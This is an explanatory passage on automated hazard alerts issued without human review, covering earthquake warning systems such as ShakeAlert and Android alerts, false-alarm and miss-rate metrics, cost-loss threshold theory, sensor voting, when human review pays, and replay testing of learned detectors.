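# Automated hazard alerts without human review: false alarms, missed events and oversight

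## How a warning is issued without a person

An automated hazard alert is a warning that software issues without a person approving it first. The best-known examples are earthquake warnings, which can reach phones seconds before the shaking does and can slow trains or close valves. Japan and the west coast of the United States have public earthquake warning systems, and Google runs another through Android phones in nearly 100 countries. Software also monitors for tsunamis, tornadoes and river floods, but for these it often alerts a forecaster instead of warning the public directly.

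All of these systems make two kinds of error. A false alarm is an alert for an event that does not then occur, as judged by the issuing system's own criterion. A missed event is one that met the criterion for a warning but triggered no alert, or triggered one too late.

### From ground motion to a phone

Earthquake warning is possible because data travels much faster than seismic waves, and the fastest seismic waves do little harm. According to the U.S. Geological Survey's *Earthquake Early Warning Overview*, P-waves move at about 6 kilometres a second and generally don't shake the ground hard, while S-waves and surface waves move at about 4 kilometres a second and do most of the damage. Sensors near the epicentre detect the P-waves and send a signal over a data network, which gets ahead of all the seismic waves.

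S-waves take 20 seconds to reach a town 80 kilometres from an earthquake's epicentre. If sensors, computers and phone networks take 10 seconds to deliver an alert, the town has a lead time, the gap between the alert's arrival and the hazard's, of 10 seconds. S-waves reach a town 30 kilometres away in less than 8 seconds, before the alert arrives.

*Phase 1 Technical Implementation Plan* (Wolfe, Ruppert and colleagues, 2025) describes what happens during those 10 seconds in ShakeAlert, the USGS system for California, Oregon and Washington. Ground sensors stream data to processing centres, where one algorithm estimates the epicentre and magnitude from very short stretches of signal and revises them many times a second. Another compares the shaking with precalculated fault patterns to estimate the rupture's length and direction. A third, which the USGS added in March 2024, uses satellite positioning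 to estimate the size of earthquakes above about magnitude 7. The software merges these results into one estimate, predicts how strongly each area will shake, and checks the prediction against preset thresholds. If the event passes, the software publishes a message, and no step in the process waits for a person.

A threshold is the score or measured value above which the software issues an alert. ShakeAlert uses a multi-parameter rule, in which several thresholds must all be met. FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* (2025) reports that Jeff McGuire, ShakeAlert's chief scientist, said the system needs data from at least four sensors. The remaining conditions depend on how the alert is delivered. According to the State of California's *Earthquake Warning California* site, the MyShake phone app requires at least magnitude 4.5 and "weak" shaking, level III on the Modified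 Mercalli scale, which ranks shaking by what people feel and what happens to buildings. Wireless Emergency Alerts, the government messages that reach phones without an app, require at least magnitude 5.0 and "light" shaking, level IV. *Shakealert Version 3, Current Status and Future Possibilities* explains that, since version 3, ShakeAlert has limited alerts to within 100 kilometres of the epicentre for the first five seconds after a detection, because much better data on more distant shaking arrive in that interval.

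The USGS publishes messages to licensed partners and the federal alerting system, which send the mass alerts. The delivery route can determine whether a correct alert arrives in time to be useful. Congressional Research Service's *The ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System* (2025) reports that the delay for phone apps is generally under five seconds, but that technical faults delayed some Wireless Emergency Alerts for longer, and those alerts often arrived after the shaking had started. People respond to an alert by dropping, covering and holding on. Machines can also respond to the same message without a human decision, with lifts stopping at the nearest floor and opening their doors, and trains slowing down.

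Google's system uses phones instead of seismic stations. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Mousavi, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) gives a timeline of its alerts for a magnitude 6.2 earthquake off Marmara Ereğlisi in Türkiye on April 23, 2025. A phone that is plugged in and lying still can act as a sensor. When its accelerometer registers a sudden change, it sends the recording and a rough location to a server, which checks whether an earthquake would explain the pattern across many phones. In this case, the server detected the earthquake from a few hundred phones, 5.3 seconds after the rupture began. The first magnitude estimate was 4.83, above Google's cut-off of 4.5, so the system immediately sent a "Be Aware" notice for weak shaking. Less than four seconds later, the estimate passed 5.0 and triggered the first "Take Action" alert, a full-screen alarm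 for places where the predicted shaking is at least moderate (level V). By 17 seconds, the estimate had reached 6.04 and the last alert had been sent.

The paper gives the total as more than 16 million users. Stogaitis (2025), in *Android Earthquake Alerts*, earlier put the first alert at 8.0 seconds and the count at over 11 million. He also co-wrote the 2026 paper, so these are best read as one company's approximate figures for its own product.

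### Fixed rules, anomaly detectors and learned models

ShakeAlert's software issues alerts by applying thresholds that people set in advance. Japan's public warning system works the same way. The Japan Meteorological Agency's system automatically estimates an earthquake's position and size, and it issues a warning when the forecast shaking reaches "lower 5" on the Japanese intensity scale, according to Xinhua's *Japan weather agency apologizes for mistakenly issuing "9.9-magnitude" earthquake warning* (2026). Google's phone system also bases its final decision on fixed thresholds for magnitude and intensity. The calculations before that step can be complex, but anyone can identify afterwards which value crossed which threshold.

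An anomaly detector flags data that depart from a model of normal conditions, and it needs no examples of the hazard. The seabed pressure gauges of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) do this without machine learning. According to NOAA's *Deep-ocean Assessment and Reporting of Tsunamis (DART®)*, each gauge fits a polynomial to its last three hours of readings and uses it to predict the tide to within a few millimetres. Every 15 seconds, it compares the new reading with the prediction. If the difference exceeds 3 centimetres, the usual threshold for the North Pacific, the gauge switches to rapid reporting for at least four hours.

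Electronic faults, or a crew recovering the instrument, can also set off such a detector, according to *Station List*, an old NOAA buoy page. These false triggers matter less than they might because the gauge doesn't warn the public. According to NOAA's *Tsunami Detection*, its data go to the agency's two tsunami warning centres, which use them to evaluate the threat.

A learned detector is one fitted to past data by machine learning. Some are anomaly detectors, and others are classifiers or forecasts that developers train on labelled events, such as past storms that did or did not produce large hail. ProbSevere, from the University of Wisconsin institute CIMSS, is of the second kind. It tracks each thunderstorm over the contiguous United States in radar and satellite images and gives the probability that within the next hour the storm will produce a tornado, hail at least an inch across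 or gusts of at least 58 miles an hour. The model uses gradient-boosted decision trees, which are small trees of yes-or-no questions built in sequence, each correcting errors left by those before it. CIMSS's *ProbSevere Quick Guide* (2025) presents the output as guidance that helps forecasters triage storms and decide on warnings. NOAA has run the current version operationally since August 2025, according to CIMSS's *ProbSevere v3*, but a probability from ProbSevere is not itself a warning.

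Learned forecasts reach the public most directly in river flooding. *Flood forecasting with machine learning models in an operational framework* (2021) describes Google's flood system, which uses neural networks and simpler linear models to predict river levels, and another learned model to map which land will be under water. In the 2021 monsoon season, the system sent more than 100 million alerts to residents, authorities and emergency organisations in India and Bangladesh. The paper's abstract lists four subsystems, from data validation to alert distribution, and none is an approval step. This is weak evidence that nobody checks the alerts, and it is not enough to classify the system as fully automated.

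The clearest cases of software alerting the public without a person are earthquake systems that use fixed rules to decide when to alert. The seabed anomaly detector and the learned storm model instead advise people. How much a system learns from data is separate from how much it does without a person, and evidence about one doesn't apply to the other.

### Counting the errors

Any yes-or-no warning has four possible outcomes. The table below gives made-up numbers for a flood alarm over 1,000 days, in the layout that Newcastle University's *Contingency Table* uses for floods.

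| | Flood | No flood |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 8 hits | 12 false alarms |
| **No alert** | 2 misses | 978 correct silences |

The *miss rate* is the share of qualifying events that got no alert, here 2 out of 10, or 20 percent. The *false-alarm ratio* is the share of alerts that were false, here 12 out of 20, or 60 percent. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless periods in which the system issued an alert, here 12 out of 990, or 1.2 percent.

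The system's false-alarm ratio is 60 percent and its false-positive rate is 1.2 percent, although both are calculated from the same 12 mistakes. The ratio divides them by the number of alerts, which is small, while the rate divides them by the number of quiet days, which is large. A resident deciding whether to believe the siren needs the false-alarm ratio and could be misled by the much lower false-positive rate. An engineer comparing two detectors on the same stream of data may prefer the false-positive rate.

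Plain accuracy is an even worse guide. The alarm in the table is right on 986 days out of 1,000, but a broken alarm that never sounds would be right on 990. Developmental Testbed Center's *Verification Statistics for Binary Categorical Forecasts* gives an early example. Finley reported 96.6 percent accuracy for his tornado forecasts in 1884, and his peers pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2 percent.

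The names are also easy to confuse, because meteorologists often call the false-positive rate the "false alarm rate", which sounds like the false-alarm ratio. *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009), a correction notice in a meteorology journal, corrects its authors' own use of "rate" where they meant "ratio". They surveyed American Meteorological Society journals from 2001 to 2007 and found that 10 of the 26 articles using the terms did so inconsistently with the accepted definitions. Mousavi and colleagues report a 1 percent "False Positive" rate for the Türkiye earthquake, but they scored only places that received an alert or should have received one. Because this leaves out places that correctly received no alert, their figure is closer to a false-alarm ratio.

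The false-positive rate of a system that monitors continuously depends on how long one harmless period is taken to be. In *CEEWS*, a presentation on California's warning system, Marty counts 106 true alerts, 3 false ones and 8 misses between October 2019 and August 2024. The false-alarm ratio is 3 out of 109, just under 3 percent, and the miss rate is 8 out of 114, or 7 percent. Over those 1,766 days, three false alerts give a false-positive rate of roughly 0.2 percent if the period is a day, or about one in 850,000 if it is a minute.

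### What counts as false

All three false alarms in Marty's count came from real earthquakes that the system had located badly, so they would not count under the strictest definition of a false alarm, which is an alert with no event behind it. An alert in December 2025 for a non-existent magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada does fit that definition. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) traces it to bad readings from five seismometers. Google's tally seems to follow the strict definition too. Live Science's *Google has turned 2 billion smartphones into a global earthquake warning system* reports 3 false alerts out of 1,279 by March 2024, two caused by thunderstorms and one by a mass notification that made phones vibrate.

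ShakeAlert's internal definition counts an alert as false if the earthquake catalogue has no matching event within 100 kilometres and 30 seconds. Lux, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Status and performance of the ShakeAlert® earthquake early warning system*, applied this definition to the 95 events that the system estimated at magnitude 4.5 or more between October 2019 and September 2023. Seven counted as false, but six of those were real earthquakes that the system had put in the wrong place. The false share is therefore 7 percent by the internal definition and 1 percent by the stricter one, which counts only alerts with no real earthquake behind them. The distance rule also affects the count of misses. Lux and colleagues list three earthquakes as "missed" that the system had detected but placed more than 100 kilometres from their actual locations.

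Neither definition covers an earthquake's size, which an alert can get badly wrong. In August 2026, five seconds after a magnitude 4.7 earthquake began, a laboratory in Chengdu, the Institute of Care-life, alerted people in Sichuan to a magnitude 7.7 earthquake. Global Times' *False alarm* (2026) gives the institute's log of the estimates, which fell to 6.4 a second later and 3.7 the second after that. A rule that requires only a real earthquake nearby at the right time would probably count this alert as a success. The institute apologised for it. Japan's agency also apologised, in October 2026, after its system estimated the magnitude of a 6.9 earthquake in Kamchatka as 9.9 and forecast shaking of 7, the top of the Japanese scale. The strongest shaking recorded in Japan was 1.

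An alert can also pass all these tests and still seem false to the person who receives it. When a magnitude 5.6 earthquake struck Mendocino County in June 2026, well over a million people in Northern California got an alert, and most of those in the Bay Area felt nothing. Robert de Groot of the USGS explained in ABC7 San Francisco's *Why Bay Area residents received alerts for Mendocino quake* (2026) that a low threshold gives people near the epicentre more time but also widens the area that gets an alert. Wolfe and colleagues likewise explain that ShakeAlert is meant to warn of potentially damaging shaking, level VI and above, and can do so in time only by alerting at a lower level. Delivery can also cause unneeded alerts. Wolfe and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by the Government Accountability Office, the auditor for Congress, that NOAA's tsunami alerts in Alaska had gone to people well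 inland, where there was no hazard.

Results for the Türkiye earthquake depend heavily on the criterion used. For "Be Aware" notices, Mousavi and colleagues find that 90 percent of the people they scored were in places that got a correct alert before the S-waves, 1 percent were alerted needlessly and 9 percent were missed. For "Take Action" alerts, about 99 percent were missed. Some 8 million people lived where the shaking reached level V, and the roughly 117,000 within the alert area could have received the alarm only 7 to 18 seconds after that shaking arrived. The magnitude estimate was too low, so the software drew the strong-shaking zone too small. Most of these people had already had the milder notice, which is of some use at midday but would have been much less useful at night, because "Be Aware" notices do not override a phone's do-not-disturb setting.

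The 90 percent figure also depends on a map that gives a generous estimate of who felt shaking. Part of the evidence is a survey shown to people searching Google for earthquake information, 97 percent of whom said they had felt shaking. The paper acknowledges that people who noticed nothing had little reason to search.

Whether an event counts as missed can depend on which earthquake catalogue is used. Google's system estimated the magnitude of an aftershock two minutes later at 4.13 and issued no alert. Three other agencies gave it magnitudes from 4.7 to 5.9, which would make it a missed event. The USGS catalogue does not list the earthquake.

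### Where a person can stand

With approval before issue, no alert goes out until a person agrees. For American tornado and severe thunderstorm warnings, a forecaster weighs radar, ProbSevere and other available information, then decides whether to issue the warning. *Development of a Human-Machine Mix for Forecasting Severe Convective Events* (2018) describes that warning system as relatively unchanged for about 65 years. Tsunami staff who expect a wave can also switch a seabed gauge to rapid reporting before its own detector has found anything.

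With supervision after issue, alerts go out automatically and a person can then correct or cancel them. ShakeAlert has staff on watch around the clock. According to McGuire's account of the Nevada alert, they checked the data after the alert went out, judged the alert false and removed the event from the web pages. In Japan, cancelling the magnitude 9.9 warning took eight minutes, which is soon enough to get trains moving again but far too late to keep them from stopping. Supervision after issue is less useful for missed events, because staff have no alert to check. If the software misses a nearby earthquake, people will feel the shaking before anyone on duty can warn them.

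A person may also only set the rules, such as the magnitude cut-off, the number of sensors and the 100-kilometre limit, and have no part in any single alert. ShakeAlert's managers test software changes on recordings of about 200 earthquakes, synthetic events and troublesome noise, and then on live data for at least two weeks, before adopting them. If the system expands to Alaska, the USGS and the state will choose the public thresholds together. People set ShakeAlert's rules beforehand and supervise the system afterwards, but nobody reviews an alert before it goes out.

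Lead time largely determines which of these arrangements is possible. The time available for review is what remains of the lead time after the alert has been delivered and people have acted on it. In the magnitude 7.0 Cape Mendocino earthquake, the maximum possible warning before potentially damaging shaking ranged from 5 to 55 seconds, depending on location, according to *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance* (Lux, Saunders and colleagues, 2026). In the Türkiye earthquake, the notice went to Istanbul about 5 seconds before the shaking. If a duty officer had taken 10 seconds to check the seismic traces, Istanbul would have had no warning, while İzmir, which had more than 70 seconds, would still have had most of its warning time.

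Slower hazards leave more time for human review. ProbSevere forecasts an hour ahead, so a forecaster can spend a minute or two on a storm, though a tornado may already be forming in that time. A flood crest on a large river can take days to travel downstream. If it is a day away, a ten-minute check before the warning is issued takes less than 1 percent of the lead time.

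## What theory says about thresholds, rare events and review

A long lead time makes human review possible, but whether review is worthwhile also depends on how many alerts are false, how much harm a false alarm does compared with a missed event, and how often the reviewer is wrong. A few simple models relate these quantities. Most of their inputs are guesses, so the models are better for finding which quantity matters most than for deciding what a particular system should do.

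### Why every threshold produces errors

In signal detection theory, a detector scores each time period. The scores have one distribution when the hazard is present and another when it is absent, and the two usually overlap. When they do, a high alert threshold misses weak events, while a low one produces false alarms from strong noise.

Sättele, Bründl and Straub (2016), in *Quantifying the effectiveness of early warning systems for natural hazards*, classify warning systems by how automated they are. Alarm systems run without a person, while experts make the final decision in warning and forecasting systems. The Illgraben, a steep catchment in the Swiss Alps, has an alarm system with fixed thresholds. Residents and tourists there cross a streambed that carries debris flows, which are fast mixtures of water and rock. The system turns on red lights and sirens at three crossings 5 to 15 minutes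 before a flow arrives.

In *Quantifying the Reliability and Effectiveness of Early Warning Systems for Natural Hazards*, Sättele (2015) took each sensor's highest daily reading over 883 days, during which there were 44 debris flows. She fitted one distribution to the readings from days with a debris flow and another to the readings from days without one. The error rates below follow from her distributions for one ground-vibration sensor, geophone 2.

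| Alarm threshold (impulses per second) | Debris flows missed | Harmless days with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 73% | 0.01% |
| 200 | 62% | 0.15% |
| 50 | 44% | 2.2% |
| 10 | 25% | 8.6% |
| 1 | 8% | 17% |

Lowering the threshold from 200 to 10 would have caught about 16 more of the 44 debris flows and caused about 70 more false alarms.

A better sensor can reduce both missed events and false alarms. Geophone 1, higher up the catchment, can detect 99.2 percent of debris flows while raising an alarm on only 0.01 percent of harmless days. Sättele attributes the difference mainly to where the sensors stand, which affects how strongly they register a debris flow and how much they pick up from animals, people and rockfalls.

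A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a detector's detection rate against its false-positive rate at every threshold. Changing the threshold moves the detector along its curve, and only a better sensor or algorithm can improve the curve. Fewer false alarms therefore don't prove that a detector has improved, because raising the threshold also reduces them.

The theory assumes that both distributions are known and do not change. The Illgraben, with 44 events in under five years, has unusually plentiful data. Even there, Sättele estimated the error rates from the same events she used to fit the distributions, so the rates are probably somewhat too low. Sättele and colleagues point out that for rare events such as large rockfalls, designers have no recordings from which to estimate the distribution.

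### The cost-loss rule

The usual way to choose a threshold is to compare costs. Suppose that acting on a warning costs C, and that if the event comes, acting avoids a loss of L. A warning costs C whether or not the event comes. Silence costs L with probability p, which is pL on average. Warning is cheaper when C is less than pL, or in other words when

p > C/L.

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the rule to Aesop's fable. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, and a wolf would take three sheep worth $200 each, then C/L is 60/600, or 10 percent. The boy should shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above that. Up to 90 percent of his alarms could then be false, and the villagers would still lose less than if he waited until he was sure.

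The rule sets a threshold on probability, but most detectors produce some other kind of score, which Bayes' theorem can convert to a probability. The odds of an event, given a score, are the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as common that score is when the hazard is present as when it is absent. At the Illgraben, the odds of a debris flow on any given day are about 1 to 19. A reading between 50 and 200 impulses per second on geophone 2 is 8.6 times as common on debris-flow days, which raises the probability from 5 percent to about 31 percent. The best threshold for this sensor would be about 50 impulses per second if clearing the crossings caused a quarter as much harm as it avoided, and about 5 if it caused a tenth as much.

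The rule assumes that the probability is right, that people always act on a warning, and that acting always avoids L. It also assumes that a single C/L applies to everyone, which is rarely true of a public alert.

### One event in ten years

A detector for a rare hazard has far more chances to raise a false alarm than to detect a real event. For example, suppose software checks every hour for a hazard that occurs once in ten years, detects 95 percent of events and has a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000. Ten years contain about 87,660 hours, all but one of them harmless, so for each event the software produces about 8.8 false alarms and, on average, 0.95 true alerts. Only about 10 percent of its alerts (0.95 out of 9.7) are therefore real.

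This would be an excellent detector. If the scores for events and non-events followed bell curves of equal width, the curves' centres would have to be 5.4 standard deviations apart to give those error rates. Detecting every event would raise the share of alerts that are real only from 9.8 to 10.2 percent. For half the alerts to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 92,000.

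A false-alarm ratio of 90 percent may be acceptable. Under the cost-loss rule, people should respond to such an alert if responding costs less than about a tenth of the loss it avoids. Getting under a table before an earthquake easily meets this condition, but stopping a factory for a day may not.

The calculation treats every hour as a separate trial with the same error rate, so a storm that triggered the software for six hours running would count as six false alarms, although the public might see it as one. The result also depends on using hours as the unit, since the same rate applied every minute would give 526 false alarms. Glahn (2005), in *Tornado-Warning Performance in the Past and Future*, discusses a version of this problem. There is no natural count of the occasions on which forecasters rightly issued no tornado warning, so anyone who wants a false-positive rate must first define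 a condition that limits the count to a plausible number.

The 95 percent is even harder to establish. A few years of operation would give a rough estimate of the false-positive rate, but at one event a decade, collecting 20 events would take two centuries.

### Limits on earthquake alerts

Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019), in *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, considered a hypothetical system that has the exact final magnitude and extent of a rupture as soon as the earthquake begins. Such a system would still make some errors, because it must predict the shaking at each user's location, and real shaking varies around the best prediction by a factor of about two.

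The team simulated 10 million earthquakes of magnitude 4 to 8, spread at random, and used this variation to draw an actual level of shaking for each one. They counted an alert for a real earthquake as false if the shaking stayed below the user's damage level. The table gives their results for a user who suffers damage when shaking exceeds 20 percent of *g*, the acceleration due to gravity. Shaking at that level is roughly "very strong."

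| Alert when the chance of damaging shaking exceeds | Damaging earthquakes that get an alert | Alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 6% |
| 50% | 28% | 31% |
| 10% | 73% | 70% |

The intuitive setting is 50 percent, which means alerting when the predicted shaking reaches the damage level. This setting misses 72 percent of damaging earthquakes because small earthquakes are so common. Earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each step up in magnitude, while the acceleration they cause only about doubles. Whatever the threshold, a great many earthquakes have predicted shaking just below it, and some of these shake harder than predicted. Only 0.051 percent of the simulated earthquakes had predicted shaking above 20 percent of *g*. Simulated earthquake histories for San Francisco, Los Angeles, Sacramento and Bakersfield gave similar proportions.

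Minson and colleagues then worked out how much of the preventable loss each setting saves, after paying for every response. In the terms used here, their formula is

saving = detected share × [1 − (C/L) ÷ (1 − false-alarm ratio)].

If the damage costs 100 times as much as acting, the 50 percent setting saves 28 percent of the preventable loss and the 10 percent setting saves 71 percent. Lowering the setting to 5 percent saves 80 percent, even though 79 percent of alerts are false. If the damage costs only twice as much as acting, the 50 percent setting saves 8 percent, and the 10 percent setting leaves the user about 49 percent worse off than with no alerts. Taking cover takes little effort, so the public is close to the 100-to-1 case. An emergency shutdown of a nuclear plant costs more than $250 million, and the team doubts that earthquake alerts are a good way to trigger one.

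Minson, Meier and colleagues (2018) found in *The limits of earthquake early warning* that users who set a low threshold, accepting alerts for weaker shaking, also get longer warnings on average.

Real systems do worse than this ideal one because they estimate an earthquake's magnitude and location from its first few seconds. For a magnitude 6 earthquake 20 kilometres away, an error of half a magnitude unit can move the predicted acceleration from below 4 percent of *g* to above 10 percent. *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes*, a simulation of the 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye, found that analyses that assume perfect knowledge leave out real-time errors, such as initially placing one of the earthquakes in the wrong location.

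The limits in the 2019 results apply only to systems that predict shaking from magnitude and location, as ShakeAlert does. Software that predicts shaking from what has already been measured nearby could reduce the variation by about 20 percent, which should reduce both kinds of error.

### If people stop responding

Minson and colleagues assume that false alarms don't become more costly as they accumulate, and suggest that unneeded alerts might serve as drills. Roulston and Smith assume that people respond less as false alarms become more common, which in their model can raise the best threshold far above C/L.

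Let q be the share of people who respond to a warning. Those who respond pay C and the rest stay exposed, so the average cost of a warning is qC + (1 − q)pL. In the simplest version of the model, forecast probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, responding costs almost nothing, and q equals the warning threshold t, so 30 percent of people would respond if the threshold were 30 percent. Events with a forecast probability above t make up 1 − t² of all events, so warnings avoid a share t(1 − t²) of the total loss. This share is greatest when t is 1/√3, or about 58 percent. If everyone responded, the best threshold would be close to zero.

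At the time, the UK Met Office used a threshold of 60 percent for its early warnings of severe weather. This looks much too high under the plain cost-loss rule, but Roulston and Smith suggest that imperfect compliance might justify it.

In the model, raising the threshold helped most when events were fairly common, C/L was 0.01 and people were only slightly put off by false alarms. The best threshold was then about 30 percent instead of 1 percent, and it cut the expected cost by more than half. When events were rare and people were very intolerant of false alarms, the improvement was less than 5 percent, because such people respond only to near-certain forecasts, which hardly ever occur for rare events. The model therefore gives little support for raising thresholds for rare disasters, where false alarms tend to be the biggest problem.

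The weak point is the assumed link between false alarms and q. Roulston and Smith chose it for convenience and describe the relationship as poorly understood, and a different choice can change the answer completely. For the Illgraben, Sättele started from 95 percent compliance, a figure based on pedestrians and cyclists at red lights, and reduced it using a curve fitted to an experiment with students. On that curve, about 12 percent of people would respond to a system with a false-alarm ratio of 90 percent. For earthquakes, *How low should we go when warning for earthquakes?* (2019) warned that knowledge of how people respond to alerts often rested on anecdotes.

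Past false alarms do not make automatic measures such as power cut-offs less likely to respond, so Sättele and colleagues leave compliance out of the calculation for them, and the plain cost-loss rule still holds. Roulston and Smith recommend that forecasters publish probabilities and let users choose their own thresholds. A railway could choose a threshold for its trains in advance, but a person whose phone sounds five seconds before the shaking has no time to weigh a probability.

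### Sensors that must agree

Designers can also reduce false alarms by requiring several sensors to agree. Suppose each of five sensors misfires with probability 0.001 at any given check, and four must agree before an alert goes out. There are five ways to choose four sensors from five, so if the misfires are independent, the probability of a false alarm at each check is about 5 × 0.001⁴, or 5 in a trillion.

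Suppose a shared fault, such as a power surge, has a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring at each check and triggers three of the sensors at once. If either of the other two then misfires, which has a probability of about 0.002, the system raises a false alarm. The fault therefore adds 0.00001 × 0.002, or 20 in a billion, to the probability of a false alarm, making one about 4,000 times more likely. At one check a second, independent misfires would cause a false alarm about once in 6,000 years, while the shared fault would cause one about every 19 months. If the fault triggered four sensors, it would cause a false alarm every time it occurred.

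The false Nevada alert of December 2025 passed ShakeAlert's four-sensor rule because five seismometers gave bad readings, and those five errors are unlikely to have been independent. Detectors trained on the same recordings could have a similar weakness, because they may all misread the same unfamiliar signal.

Voting can also cause misses. If each of the five sensors independently detects 95 percent of events, at least four will detect the same event 98 percent of the time, which is better than one sensor alone. If each detects only 80 percent, that figure falls to 74 percent, which is worse than one sensor alone. The break-even point is a detection rate of about 87 percent per sensor.

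The Illgraben system uses a looser rule. Geophone 1 can trigger the alarm alone. Otherwise, at least one geophone and one flow-depth radar further down must agree. *Reliability and effectiveness of early warning systems for natural hazards* (Sättele, Bründl and Straub, 2015) presents a way to evaluate such systems, and Sättele's thesis gives the results for the Illgraben. She used a Bayesian network, which links the probabilities of events from the debris flow to the red light, and searched about 59,000 combinations of thresholds. The best combination detected 99.5 percent of debris flows and gave a false alarm on 0.025 percent of harmless days. Two of the five sensors contributed almost nothing.

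All five sensors send their alarms to the valley through one modem and one mobile network. If either fails, the system protects nobody, however many sensors detect the event. Losing geophone 1, by far the best sensor, would reduce the system's effectiveness only from 94 to 76 percent. Sättele defines effectiveness as the detection rate multiplied by the compliance rate.

In her model, equipment failures reduce detection by only about a third of a percent. That figure assumes that a diagnostic tool reveals every fault within a day, and it relies on rough estimates for hazards such as lightning and vandalism, which had not yet damaged the system. The model also assumes that each sensor's reading depends only on whether a debris flow occurred that day, so it would treat a rockfall that shook two geophones at once as two unrelated errors.

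### When a human check pays

A reviewer who must approve each alert can remove false alarms, but can also block true alerts and delays the rest. Suppose a system would issue F false alarms a year, each costing C, and H true alerts, each averting a loss of L after the cost of acting. The reviewer removes a share r of the false alarms, which saves rFC. Blocking a share b of the true alerts loses bHL. If delay destroys a share s of the value of the remaining true alerts, it loses another (1 − b)sHL. Review pays when

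rFC > HL[b + (1 − b)s].

Suppose a system issues nine false alarms and one true alert a year, close to the ratio in the rare-event example. Each false alarm causes 1 unit of harm, and each true alert prevents 20. A reviewer who removes 80 percent of false alarms and blocks 5 percent of true alerts prevents 7.2 units of false-alarm harm a year. For a slow flood, where delay destroys 2 percent of an alert's value, the combined loss from blocking and delay is 20 × 0.069, or about 1.4 units a year, so review is clearly worthwhile. For an earthquake, where delay destroys all of the value, the loss is 20 units, so review causes a net loss of 12.8 units a year. Review breaks even when delay destroys about a third of the alert's value.

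When delay removes all of an alert's value, the loss is HL for any b, so the reviewer's accuracy on true alerts doesn't matter. Even a reviewer who caught every false alarm would help only if false alarms caused more loss than true alerts prevented, and switching the system off would then work just as well. Minson and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the timing alone, saying that nobody has time to approve an earthquake alert before it goes out.

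The flood result depends on how much loss a true alert averts. If a true alert averted 200 units instead of 20, blocking 5 percent of true alerts would lose 10 units a year, more than the 7.2 saved. With these error rates, review stops being worthwhile once a true alert averts about 104 times the loss caused by a false alarm. For a very deadly hazard, a reviewer therefore has to be extremely reluctant to block an alert, even when there is plenty of time.

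In practice, r and b are linked, although the formula treats them as separate numbers. A reviewer applies a threshold too, so one who rejects more false alarms will usually reject more true alerts as well. A reviewer who sees only the readings that misled the software may also make the same mistake. Removing 80 percent of false alarms probably requires other evidence, such as camera footage or a phone call to someone at the site.

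Sättele and colleagues quantified the effect of the human threshold for evacuation at an unstable rock face above Preonzo, in southern Switzerland. Sensors alerted geologists automatically, and a crisis team decided whether to evacuate the factories below. In May 2012 the team evacuated them, let people return when the movement slowed, and evacuated them again before about 300,000 cubic metres of rock fell on May 15. The researchers then simulated two kinds of decision-maker. The cautious one evacuated if 20 percent of the sensors' forecasts pointed to a collapse the next day, or if fewer than six sensors still worked. The risk-tolerant one waited for 50 percent, or for fewer than three working sensors. The cautious rule had a high chance of getting people out in time, however many sensors there were at the start. Under the risk-tolerant rule that chance never exceeded 85 percent, but evacuations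 cost less.

These simulations cover only one slope and one collapse, and the two rules are a crude substitute for a crisis team. Sättele and colleagues say that most human decisions do not follow such rules. As a fallback, they suggest rating decision-makers as low, medium or high and assigning each rating a detection rate, for example 90 percent for "low" and 99 percent for "high". These rates are assumed, so an agency cannot use them to determine its own r and b. The results also depend on how the model defines success. It counts an evacuation on May 15 as correct, but Sättele concludes that the evacuation was unnecessary in hindsight because the rock stopped before it reached the factories.

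The formula also leaves out the reviewer's pay, any alerts the reviewer adds when the software misses something, and any effect of false alarms on trust, which would make removing false alarms more valuable. It applies only when staff approve alerts before issue. If staff instead supervise alerts after issue, the alerts go out at once, so s is zero, but staff can save only the part of C that people have not yet incurred when the cancellation arrives. The cancellation took eight minutes for Japan's magnitude 9.9 warning.

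## Tests on recorded data: accuracy and drift of learned detectors

The error rates in these formulas usually come from a replay test. Engineers feed the detector recordings that include some real events, in the order the data first arrived, and compare its alerts with an independent list of what happened. The test puts nobody at risk, and engineers can run several detectors on the same data. But a detector often does worse in use than in replay, and how much worse depends on details of the test that the reported percentage leaves out.

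### A fixed-rule baseline

Kohler, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Earthquake early warning ShakeAlert 2.0*, ran ShakeAlert's software on recordings of 25 earthquakes of magnitude 5.0 or more, 60 of magnitude 3.5 or more, and some unusual signals. For magnitude 5.0 and above, the false-alert rate was 8 percent and the miss rate was 16 percent. For magnitude 3.5 and above, the false-alert rate was 10 percent and the miss rate was 36.7 percent. ShakeAlert uses fixed thresholds, so these figures are a rough baseline for learned detectors, but the hazards differ too much for a close comparison.

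If a detector missed four of 25 recorded earthquakes, its miss rate on those recordings would be 16 percent. With so few events, its long-run miss rate could plausibly be between 6 and 35 percent (a 95 percent confidence interval), even if future earthquakes resemble the recorded ones.

An operator can't use the false-alert rate to estimate the number of false alerts per year, because the chosen recordings don't represent a fixed period of time. The same software could have scored worse if the engineers had added more troublesome noise to the set.

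### How replay flatters a learned detector

A learned detector is fitted to recordings, so testing it on the same recordings would mostly measure how well it fits data it was trained on. Developers therefore hold some recordings back for testing. In five-fold cross-validation, they divide the recordings into five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until every part has been used for testing.

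Ledingham, Xu and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Post-Wildfire Debris-Flow Prediction* to compare 15 models that predict whether rain on burned slopes will cause a debris flow. Each of their 1,550 records describes one burned basin in one storm, and debris flows occurred in 334 of them. Earlier studies had mostly divided their data into training and test sets only once, and a small difference in performance between two models can then be due to chance. Ledingham and colleagues repeated the five-fold procedure ten times, dividing the data differently each time.

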